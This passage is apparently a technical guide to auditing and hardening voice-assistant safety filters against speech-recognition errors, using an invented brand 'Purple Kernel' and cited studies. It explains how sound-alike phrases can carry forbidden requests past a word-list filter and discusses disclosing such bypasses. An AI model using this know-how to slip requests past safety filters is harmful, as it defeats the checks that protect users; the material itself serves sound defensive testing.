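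Most of the names should consist of ordinary words, because recognisers miss rare words much more often. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three recognisers on human recordings of read sentences. In one collection, the recogniser under study missed 1.5% of common words and 33% of very rare ones (those occurring less than about once in three million words). In another collection, it missed 67% of the very rare words. A name made of invented syllables is rarer still. If the list held only such names, the filter would fail so often that any effect of phone distance would be hard to see.

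The developer also needs a way to tell whether the assistant understood a name that the filter missed. One option is to give the assistant a fact sheet with a different four-digit order code for each brand. If someone asks for Purple Kernel's order code and the reply contains the right number, the assistant has identified the brand. (The fact sheet also shows the assistant all the names, so it will probably recover them more often than it would in real use.)

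For each name, a program then finds the closest phrase that people use. It swaps the published insertion and deletion weights because this is a search for misses. The closest phrase to "Purple Kernel" is "purple colonel", at a distance of zero. The 200 names with the smallest distances form the near group.

Two more groups of 200 show whether the near group is special:

- **Random names.** The developer draws these from the other 1,800, matching the near group for number of phones and for how common the words are. Short names tend to have closer neighbours, so without matching the audit might only show that recognisers struggle with short names.
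- **Names chosen by spelling.** These are the names that are closest to an ordinary phrase in letters. By spelling, "purple kennel" is one edit from "Purple Kernel" and "purple colonel" is four, the reverse of the order by sound.

If the near group fails no more often than the random names, phone distance doesn't predict misses in this system. If it fails more often than the random names but no more often than the spelling group, the developer didn't need to convert anything to phones. The developer should write down what would count as each result before making any recordings.

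### Recording and logging

At least ten people with a range of accents should record a question about every name in the three groups. At five seconds a question, 600 names take each person 50 minutes. To test for over-blocking, the same people should read a sentence containing each name's ordinary counterpart, such as "Where can I buy a toy purple colonel?" They should read everything in random order, without knowing which group a name belongs to. Synthetic voices can read the same sentences for comparison.

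The developer then plays each recording to the system several times to see how consistently each error occurs. These repeats don't increase the sample size, because a recording played ten times is still one person saying one sentence.

During the audit the filter should record its verdict without acting on it. If it cut off the requests it caught, there would be no reply to show whether the assistant had understood them. With the transcript, verdict and reply in separate columns, a log might look like this:

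| Spoken | Transcript | Filter | Reply | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Kernel | purple kernel | Block | Right code | Correct block |
| Purple Kernel | purple colonel | Pass | Right code | Failure |
| Purple Kernel | purple colonel | Pass | "Which company?" | Miss without an answer |
| purple colonel | purple kernel | Block | Suggests a toy shop | Over-blocking |

A log that held only the final outcome would merge the second and third rows or lose the reason for them.

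Schönherr and colleagues took two precautions with their smart speakers that are worth copying. They regularly played the real wake words to check that every device was still responding, and restarted any that wasn't. A developer can similarly type a listed name now and then to check that the filter still blocks it. They also had two people classify each trigger independently, and agreement was at least 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In a filter audit, two people could judge any unclear replies without knowing which group the name came from.

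### A worked example

In this example, a name fails the audit if, in more than half of its human recordings, the filter passes the transcript and the reply contains the right code. Counting every name that gets through at least once would be a poor rule, because the total would grow with the number of recordings. A name that gets through 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent recordings. Borodin and colleagues recommend reporting the rate for a single attempt next to any figure that pools several, which also applies here.

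Suppose the results are as follows, with no name in more than one group:

| Group | Names | Failures | Failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near in sound | 200 | 12 | 6 |
| Near in spelling | 200 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Random | 200 | 4 | 2 |

The near group failed three times as often as the random one, a difference of four percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ names, is

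(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With rates of 0.06 and 0.02 and 200 names in each group, the square root is 0.0195 and the interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. The interval barely excludes zero, and the formula is unreliable with as few as four failures. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives a 7% chance of a split at least this uneven if distance made no difference. The true failure rate could be anywhere from the same as the controls' to about nine times as high.

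Twelve failures against four is promising but not convincing. If the true rates were 6% and 2%, the developer would need about 370 names in each group for an 80% chance of a clear result. The evidence that phones work better than spelling is weaker still, with an interval from −1.7 to 6.7 points.

The near group contains 12 of the 23 known failures, or 52%, but this figure can overstate the share of all failures that the search found, because the developer tested only 400 of the other 1,800 names. If the random group is typical of those 1,800, which is only roughly true because of the matching, about 36 of them would fail and the near group's share would drop to 25%. Given the uncertainty in the random group's failure rate, the share could be anywhere from 12% to 46%.

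A developer needs two figures to measure over-blocking. The sentences with ordinary counterparts are a stress test of how the filter handles innocent phrases that sound as much like listed names as possible. They don't show how often the filter would block a real customer, so the developer also has to play a large sample of everyday requests. If the filter blocks none of 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests with no blocks.

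### How the numbers can mislead

If the developer adjusts the weights until the known failures rank near the top, testing the search on those same failures can make it look better than it is. Names are easy to invent, so the developer can make a second list for tuning and keep the first for the test. The two lists shouldn't share words, because weights that happen to suit a shared word such as "kernel" would look better on the test than they are.

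Decisions made partway through cause a similar problem. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, compared synthetic and real Turkish speech and set their pass marks before computing any results. Borodin and colleagues found unclear trends in their first 300 sentences, then added 200 more with many rare words. They disclosed the addition and labelled that part of their analysis exploratory. A developer who extends an audit after a disappointing result should also disclose the extension and label the affected analysis exploratory.

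One confusion can also cause several failures. Suppose five of the twelve failing names contain the word "Kernel" and the recogniser wrote "colonel" in all of them. Those five count as one discovery, so the near group has eight separate failures, and the interval for the difference becomes −1.3 to 5.3 points. The simplest way to prevent this is to use each word in only one name. Otherwise the developer can resample, as both Tuncer's and Borodin's teams did with sentences. A program draws sentences at random thousands of times, keeping all the transcripts of each sentence together, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For brand names, it should keep together all the names that share a word.

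Synthetic voices are the hardest of these problems to fix. When a recogniser gets a synthetic name wrong, the voice may have mispronounced it. In an example from Borodin and colleagues, all three recognisers transcribed "Phoebe" correctly when a person said it, but none transcribed any of eight synthetic versions correctly. Two of the recognisers usually wrote the synthetic versions as "fuby".

Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, measured how often this happens. They counted a recogniser's failure on a synthetic clip as a false alarm if it correctly transcribed a person saying the same sentence and at least one other recogniser also failed on the clip. For four of their five recognisers, 21% to 34% of all synthetic clips produced false alarms. Typical causes were weak consonants and endings, which turned "officers" into "offices" and "asked"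 into "ask".

Synthetic voices have improved since then, but the problem remains. In Tuncer and colleagues' main experiment, 23% to 29% of recogniser-sentence pairs had an error only in the synthetic version. They also calculated that 507 synthetic sentences in a stock voice were about as useful as nine real recordings for estimating a recogniser's true error rate. Copying each speaker's voice and recording conditions raised that number to 122 at best.

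Copying the speaker's voice also made it easier to tell which sentences were hard to recognise. With one voice engine, the correlation between difficulty in synthetic and real speech rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Another engine reached 0.62, but recognisers' error rate was 10 percentage points lower on its speech than on the real recordings. Synthetic voices can therefore help a developer decide what to record first, but failure rates should be measured on recordings of people.

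*Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of whether audio models give in to users' wrong suggestions, included a small check with more reassuring results. Three people recorded 100 maths questions, and one model's baseline scores were 95.7% on their recordings and 95.0% on a synthetic voice. But maths questions rarely depend on an unusual name. *SP-MCQA* (2025), which tested whether listeners could pick out key facts in synthetic speech, found that even leading synthetic voices made phonetic errors on names, numbers and abbreviations.

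Giving the synthetic voice a dictionary pronunciation doesn't always help. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a method in which someone says the word once and the voice copies the pronunciation. Its phone error score on 225 dictionary words was 0.30, compared with 0.45 to 0.69 for four systems that worked from dictionary phones. Some contrasts may still need human speakers. The instructions for creating mispronounced test words in *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) rule out swapping S and Z at the end of a word, because the difference is undetectable in synthetic speech.

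In a filter audit, it would be a mistake to discard names that the recogniser also gets wrong when people say them, because those are the names the developer is looking for. Borodin and colleagues found that discarding such names also skews a test of synthetic voices, though the mistake would be worse in an audit.

### Other ways to find failures

The strongest alternative to the search is reading the whole list aloud. One person can record all 2,000 names in under three hours, and this finds failures whether or not the names resemble anything. Recording only the near group takes 17 minutes and, in the invented example, covers a quarter of the failures. The time saved matters if the developer wants to test many accents and sentences or has a much longer list, but a developer with a few dozen real brand names has little reason to rank them first. The search is more clearly useful for finding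 over-blocking, because nobody can record every innocent phrase.

A developer can learn how often failures happen in practice only by checking real requests, with customers' consent. People listen to a sample, correct the transcripts and run the filter on the original and corrected versions. However, if only 100 requests in every million are forbidden, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one on average.

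A second recogniser can narrow this down, so that people review only the requests that the filter passed on the first transcript but would block on the second. This leaves a large gap, because it misses any name that both recognisers get wrong. When the recogniser in Borodin and colleagues' study missed a word in human speech, at least one of the other two got it right only 54% of the time in one collection and 55% in the other.

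A speech round trip, in which a program synthesises text and transcribes the result, can test every name in dozens of sentences overnight. It also finds errors unrelated to similar sounds, but it produces false alarms. CrossASR, the testing tool that Lau and colleagues used, counts a clip as a failure only if another recogniser transcribes it correctly. It sets aside clips that every recogniser gets wrong, because the synthetic voice may have caused the error. With rare names, that rule would also set aside many real failures. In human speech, all three of Borodin and colleagues' recognisers missed 22% of the very rare words in one collection and 42% in the other.

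The recogniser's own scores may be the best guide where they are available. Many recognisers can return an n-best list, which gives their most likely transcripts in order. If "purple colonel" scores almost as high as the correct transcript when someone says "Purple Kernel", the developer can see that the recogniser might confuse the two. These scores also reflect how common each phrase is, which phone distance ignores. But they require recordings, they apply to one version of one recogniser, and some commercial services return only the text.

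Software can also predict confusions from text alone. Lau and colleagues mention PROPHET, a tool that predicts which words a recogniser will get wrong, so that testers can try the most likely failures first. Jeon's embeddings did about as well as phone distance at recovering missing words, and comparing two embeddings is far quicker than calculating an edit distance. Jeon warns that the embeddings may do badly on long strings such as postal addresses, and advises checking the predictions of several versions.

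Jeon also suggests searching a large collection of transcribed recordings for speech that sounds close to a wake word but has a different transcript. A developer could use the same method to find recordings of real people's speech for the over-blocking test.

To compare the methods fairly, a developer would spend the same number of hours on each and count the separate failures found. The methods are likely to find different failures, so a developer with time for two should probably pair the sound-alike search with a method that doesn't depend on similar sounds.

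### Who should hold the results

The results for Purple Kernel are safe to publish in full. For a real safety filter, publishing the phrases that get through would help attackers as much as the people repairing it. The ranking needs little protection, since anyone who can guess the listed phrases can produce it with a pronouncing dictionary. An attacker would still not know which candidates work, so the developer should restrict the test log to those who need it for repairs.

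Schönherr and colleagues published their verified wake-word triggers to encourage further research. Those triggers usually cause no more than an unwanted recording, but a phrase that gets a dangerous request past a filter is closer to a jailbreak. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but be allowed to describe their findings in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed. For a sound-alike audit, that would mean publishing the method, the sample sizes and the failure rates for each accent, but not the phrases.

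Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected companies about flaws they find. This matters especially here because many products use the same recogniser, so a name that one company's filter misses may get past others too. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

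Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, but most of the forms ask only for the model's name. A report on a misheard phrase should also identify the recogniser and its version, the filter's settings and the speaker's accent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute advise making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also advise companies to review their own systems and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outside reports.

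A shared collection of failures would help companies that use the same recogniser, but Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws attracts attackers. Their reporting tool keeps no copies of reports by default and lets the reporter choose who receives each one. Outside researchers may still have trouble finding someone to report to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A misheard phrase that defeats a safety filter would probably be excluded too.

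## What reduces misses without blocking innocent speech?

A filter can reduce misses by matching forbidden phrases by sound instead of spelling. It can convert the transcript to speech sounds and look for anything close to a listed phrase, or search the recording directly with keyword spotting. But if "Siri" is on the list, "city" becomes a possible match, even when a customer really said "city".

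In an invented example, an assistant receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The matcher catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That means 90 harmful requests caught and 9,999 false alarms, so only about one in 112 flagged requests is harmful. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would still leave about 1,000 false alarms.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. *FLAME* (2025), a paper on moderating chatbots, calculates that a 1% false-alarm rate per message would affect 4.9% of five-message chats. In real use, the share of affected sessions was only about 1.8 times the per-message rate.

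Real matchers make more errors when phrases sound alike. *CORD-KWS* (Gundluru, Arigala and Kodukula, 2026) describes a keyword spotter that can be set to detect any phrase a developer types in. Its reported equal error rate was 0.43% for phrases that sounded different from the keyword and 9.64% for phrases that sounded similar. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of keywords the spotter misses equals the share of other phrases it wrongly accepts. Nine of the fifteen earlier systems in the paper's comparison had rates above 20% on the similar phrases.

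Those rates are for comparing one clip with one keyword, but a filter compares each request with every phrase on its list. At a false alarm rate of 0.43% per comparison, a list of 200 phrases would flag 58% of innocent clips if the errors were independent. To avoid this, a developer would have to set a much stricter threshold and accept more misses.

Phone matching is therefore more useful for deciding which requests need a second check, much as a smart speaker passes possible wake words to a larger recogniser. If the second check also caught 90% of the harmful requests it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones, the two together would catch 81 of the 100 harmful requests and raise about 100 false alarms. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two checks make independent errors, and a request that sounds like a listed phrase is probably hard for both.

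### Checking several transcripts

A filter can check the recogniser's n-best list instead of only its first choice. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty* (Dighe, Su and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which someone said "five", and the recogniser put "hive" first and "five" second. A filter with "five" on its word list would catch this only if it checked the second entry. But a filter that blocks whenever any alternative contains a listed word would also block people who said "hive", if "five" appeared among their alternatives.

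A trained model can weigh the alternatives. Dighe and colleagues, at Apple, asked a language model to decide whether someone was talking to a voice assistant or to another person:

| Model | Measure | One transcript | Eight transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | Assistant speech accepted | 91.5% | 85.9% |
| Without extra training | Other speech wrongly accepted | 30.0% | 43.0% |
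| Trained for the task | Assistant speech accepted | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Trained for the task | Other speech wrongly accepted | 8.3% | 4.7% |

Adding the alternatives to the prompt made the untrained model worse on both measures. After training, adding them nearly halved the false alarms. The drop was larger when the model had to accept 95% of assistant speech, from 55.8% to 11.0%.

Their second experiment, spotting ten command words, is closer to a word list. Matching the recogniser's first choice gave 94.5% accuracy, training on single transcripts gave 97.0%, and using eight alternative transcripts gave 97.5%. Most of the improvement came from learning how the recogniser tends to transcribe words. For the word "up", the share caught rose from 55.1% to 84.5% with training alone, and to 85.7% with the alternatives.

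Context may improve results further. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports gains of roughly 20% to 40% when a trained classifier had both the user's previous request and a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty. However, none of these experiments tested a safety filter, and an n-best list can't help if the right name is missing from it. Rare names may often be missing, since Bao recovered almost none of the lost accuracy by transcribing each question five times.

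### Correcting the transcript first

Another approach is to repair the text before the filter reads it. Singh, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR*, do this in three steps:

1. A language model hides each word in turn and estimates how likely it is in that context. The program flags up to five of the least likely words.
2. A neural network trained on a graph of similar phones proposes replacements that sound like each flagged word.
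3. A second language model chooses the replacement that best fits the sentence, or keeps the original.

The graph limits how far the language model can rewrite what someone said. Singh and colleagues added noise to recordings until the recogniser got 60% of English words wrong, and their method reduced this to 32%. A rival method that relied on a language model without the graph reached 39%. The results varied a good deal by type of error (200 samples of each):

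| Type of error | Words wrong before | Words wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-sounding word | 40% | 15% |
| Name | 51% | 19% |
| Added words | 49% | 37% |
| Dropped words | 73% | 71% |

The improvement on names is encouraging for word lists. But the first step looks for words that seem out of place, so it would miss errors that still make sense, such as "Brazil" for "Bradford". The last step favours the word that best fits the context, so it could replace a rare brand name with a common word.

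Correcting transcripts can also reduce over-blocking. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) found that commercial speech recognisers put taboo words in transcripts of popular children's videos. One recogniser transcribed "craft ideas" as "crap ideas", and a language model restored "craft".

*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough upper limit on how much correcting transcripts can improve a toxicity filter. The researchers checked the transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish clips by hand and corrected the 21% that contained errors. The text filters improved only slightly, because most of their mistakes came from the classifiers rather than the transcripts. Their false alarms on clips that mentioned groups such as women or Muslims hardly changed.

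Gains may also be small when a program corrects only slight errors, because the filter already catches most requests that contain them. In the earlier example, half of the 200 misheard requests had slight errors, and the filter let through 10 of those and 90 of the severe ones. Correcting every slight error would halve the number of misheard requests but reduce the number that got through only from 100 to 90. The gain could be much larger with a word list, because even a slight error in a listed name lets the request through.

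The developer also has to correct the text before it reaches the filter. Correcting only the assistant's copy would help the assistant understand requests the filter had missed, so harmful misses would go up.

### Training the filter on mistranscribed text

A developer can train the filter to handle transcription errors instead of removing them. Kang and colleagues converted the training text for AudioGuard's content filter to speech and back, so that the filter learned from text with realistic mistakes. Content accuracy rose from 0.902 to 0.936 on one set of clips and from 0.932 to 0.959 on another. The average rose from 0.917 to 0.948, which cut the filter's errors by a little over a third.

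Those figures come from AudioSafetyBench, the benchmark Kang and colleagues built for the system. Their selection rules affect what the figures mean. They kept an unsafe clip only if it was intelligible, an existing transcript filter had missed it, and a human check confirmed that it clearly broke the rules. They also dropped any clip on which their three annotators disagreed.

The second rule makes the benchmark harder than ordinary unsafe speech, because it removes what existing filters already catch. The other rules make it easier, because they remove garbled and debatable clips, which are among the most likely to cause errors. So 0.948 is not a reliable estimate of the share of harmful speech the filter would catch in use.

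The English content set is balanced, with 4,275 unsafe clips and 4,275 innocent ones chosen to be difficult. If the test sets are balanced too, an accuracy of 0.948 means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to about 10%. Kang and colleagues don't say how the errors divide between the two. In a million mostly innocent requests, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections, although everyday speech should cause fewer false alarms than these clips.

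Round trips also misrepresent real errors. Lau and colleagues found that some failures occur only with synthetic speech. Other mistakes by the synthesiser don't appear in the transcript. *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News* (2026) reports that listeners confirmed 55 synthesiser misreadings, and that a recogniser still wrote the expected words for 46 of them. A filter trained on such transcripts would have no examples of those errors.

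### Classifying the audio

A classifier that works on the recording avoids the transcript altogether. AudioGuard's sound branch does this for voices and noises, though not for words, and it accounts for most of the system's lead over others. On the benchmark's main speech set, AudioGuard was right about both the voice and the content in 83% of clips, compared with 36% for Gemini 3. On content alone, AudioGuard scored 0.936 from transcripts and Gemini 3 scored 0.934 from the audio, so hearing the words directly gave no visible advantage on these intelligible clips. (The published results also contain a contradiction. On another set, AudioGuard got both parts right 89% of the time, although its sound branch alone was right only 79% of the time.)

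*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies speech directly from the audio. It averages the output of Whisper's audio-analysis stage over the whole clip and feeds the result to a small classifier. This takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card, and the classification is ready before the full transcript. The classifier doesn't use the later stage in which Whisper picks likely words, but any confusion in how Whisper analyses the sounds still affects it.

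Ranjan and colleagues report 99.16% accuracy on 947 clips, with 2.33% of harmful inputs missed. They describe the test set as balanced in their abstract, but their detailed results list 300 harmful clips and 647 safe ones, with seven misses and one false alarm.

Actors recorded the clips in a studio. The harmful clips were attempts to manipulate a voice assistant, while the published examples of safe clips include requests for the weather and a timer, so the two classes were probably easy to tell apart. Four of the seven misses had background noise, and the false alarm combined a non-native accent with two people talking at once, conditions that are common outside a studio.

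Roblox tests its audio classifier on real voice chat. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages and Sharper Detection* (2026) gives an overall recall (the share of abusive clips caught) of 61% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The model's documentation lists 67.9% for English, 75.2% for Polish and 29.5% for Czech. Applying the English figures and those of VoiceSHIELD-Small to the earlier million requests gives this comparison:

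| Filter | Source of the rates | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone matcher | Invented | 90 | 9,999 |
| VoiceSHIELD-Small | Studio recordings | 98 | About 1,500 |
| Roblox classifier | Real voice chat in English | 68 | 9,999 |

The VoiceSHIELD-Small estimate is based on a single false alarm, so the true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 8,700. Roblox also reports that 68.5% of the English clips its classifier flagged were abusive. That figure implies that about 3% of the test clips were abusive, which is why it looks much better than the table. If 100 requests in a million were harmful, fewer than 1% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

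An audio classifier can also learn to miss the same abuse that a transcript filter misses. According to Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), the company labelled training clips by transcribing them and running a text classifier on the transcripts. If the recogniser misheard an abusive word, the clip could enter the training data labelled as harmless. The current version learned from 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people. The human labels should correct some of these mistakes.

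Bell and colleagues found that access to audio mainly reduced false alarms. Their audio classifier raised no false alarms on clips that annotators found ambiguous, whereas a similar transcript-only model raised some. But another text-only classifier also raised none, and the audio classifier had the lowest overall score of the four systems they tested.

### Training on made-up sound-alikes

A sound-alike search can also supply training examples. In *GraphemeAug* (2025), Zhang, Partridge and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed up to three letters of "Hey Google" to produce phrases such as "Hey Poogle" and "Hevy Gologlu". They synthesised 10,000 of these and trained a wake-word detector to reject them.

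The researchers measured the chance that the detector would score a real "Hey Google" above a sound-alike. For made-up phrases, this rose from 96.9% to 98.8%, which the paper calls a 61% improvement because the gap to a perfect score shrank from 3.1 points to 1.2. Performance on ordinary speech barely changed. A detector trained on variants with a single changed letter also improved on recordings of people saying real English sound-alikes, from 97.8% to 99.0%.

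Variety mattered more than the number of edits. Training on real sound-alikes instead of made-up ones lowered the score on made-up phrases to 91.7%, which was worse than training without any sound-alikes. Zhang and colleagues edited letters for convenience and acknowledge that editing phones (individual speech sounds) would match the sound more directly. Gundluru and colleagues used phone edit distance to choose difficult examples for their keyword spotter, which reduced the error rate of a small version on similar phrases from 14.9% to 13.7%.

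For a safety filter, this training would mainly reduce over-blocking. It could also reduce misses, because a filter that raises fewer false alarms can run at a more sensitive threshold. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that sound-alikes too close to the keyword may teach a detector to reject the keyword itself. The risk is greater for a text filter. If the recogniser often writes "city" for "Siri", a filter trained to pass every "city" would always miss "Siri" in those cases.

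### Asking the speaker

When an assistant isn't sure what someone said, it can ask. According to *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), older spoken dialogue systems used recognition confidence to decide whether to accept, confirm or reject a request, but current audio agents have largely abandoned this approach.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a design for controlling groups of drones by voice, uses two confidence thresholds. The system carries out a command if its confidence is above the higher threshold, asks for confirmation if it is between the two, and asks for clarification if it is below the lower one. It always asks for confirmation of critical commands, such as aborting a mission. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, similarly calls for agents to clear up any ambiguity before an irreversible action but not before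 a simple lookup.

A speech recognizer's confidence is a weak guide to which words it got wrong. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, trained a program to find errors that a clearer recording would have fixed and ask the speaker to repeat only that part. In tests on recordings of meetings and dinner parties, with the program set so that 70% of its alarms were correct, it found 10% to 49% of these errors, depending on the collection. The repetitions reduced word errors by up to 24%. Homophones are harder, because saying "cereal" more clearly doesn't distinguish it from "serial".

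Even a clear answer to a clarifying question may not correct the transcript. In one example from *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system still wrote "Zoe". But in another example, several rounds of questions reduced the share of wrong words from 41.0% to 2.4%.

Asking users to confirm what they meant works best when they want the assistant to understand them correctly. Someone trying to get around a filter can confirm the innocent reading. The question may still be useful, because when a speech-native assistant asks "Do you mean Siri, Apple's assistant?", it puts its interpretation into words that a filter on its replies can check.

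### Checking the reply or the action

An output check examines what the assistant is about to say or do. If the side transcript has "city" but the assistant begins to compare Siri with its rivals, the reply reveals the mistake. The check also avoids most false alarms from sound-alikes, because an innocent question about a city produces an answer about a city.

This independence depends on how the guard is designed. *FreoStream* (2026) describes a guard that checks each new piece of a reply together with the user's original query. In a voice assistant, that query could be the same faulty transcript that caused the input filter's error. A guard that checks only the reply avoids this problem, but it may lack the context to assess a short answer such as "Yes, it's quite good."

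Timing matters more in speech than in text, because the assistant can't take back what the user has already heard. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025), a design for health-related assistants, holds the whole draft until it passes a judge model and a set of word scanners. *SentGuard* (2026) shortens the wait by checking a reply sentence by sentence while the model is still writing. A voice assistant could hold back each sentence until it passed, which would add a short delay before speaking.

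If an assistant can take actions, a developer can check each proposed action without using speech recognition. For example, a rule requiring confirmation for changes to privacy settings would have stopped the misheard smart-home command about screen brightness. But a permission check can't detect a wrong detail in a permitted action, such as a misheard order number, so the assistant still needs to read such details back to the user.

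### Where each remedy acts

Of the four conditions for a harmful miss, the remedies change only the first two, the recogniser writing other words and the filter passing them:

| Remedy | Condition it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-level matching | Filter passes the words | False alarms on sound-alikes |
| Filtering the n-best list | Filter passes the words | Access to the list and training |
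| Transcript correction | Recogniser writes other words | New errors and delay |
| Training on round trips | Filter passes the words | Dependence on synthetic errors |
| Audio classifier | Filter passes the words | Labelled speech and false alarms |
| Training on sound-alikes | Filter passes the words, through a more sensitive threshold | Misses if the examples are too close |
| Confirmation | Recogniser writes other words | Interruptions |
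| Output check | None of the four | Delay before the reply |

None of these measures makes the assistant less likely to work out what a sound-alike phrase means. Few developers would want that, since it would also stop the assistant from understanding innocent requests. Whether the assistant refuses depends on its training and instructions.

With an output check, a miss requires a fifth condition, that the check fails to stop the reply. In the earlier example, a speech-native assistant answered 18 of 1,000 forbidden requests. An output check that stopped 80% of those replies would leave about four, even with the recogniser and input filter unchanged. The 80% is invented, and it would be lower if the output check shared the input filter's weaknesses. *Preventing Another Tessa* recommends a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the reply, and it makes sense to use different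 model families for the input filter and output check too.
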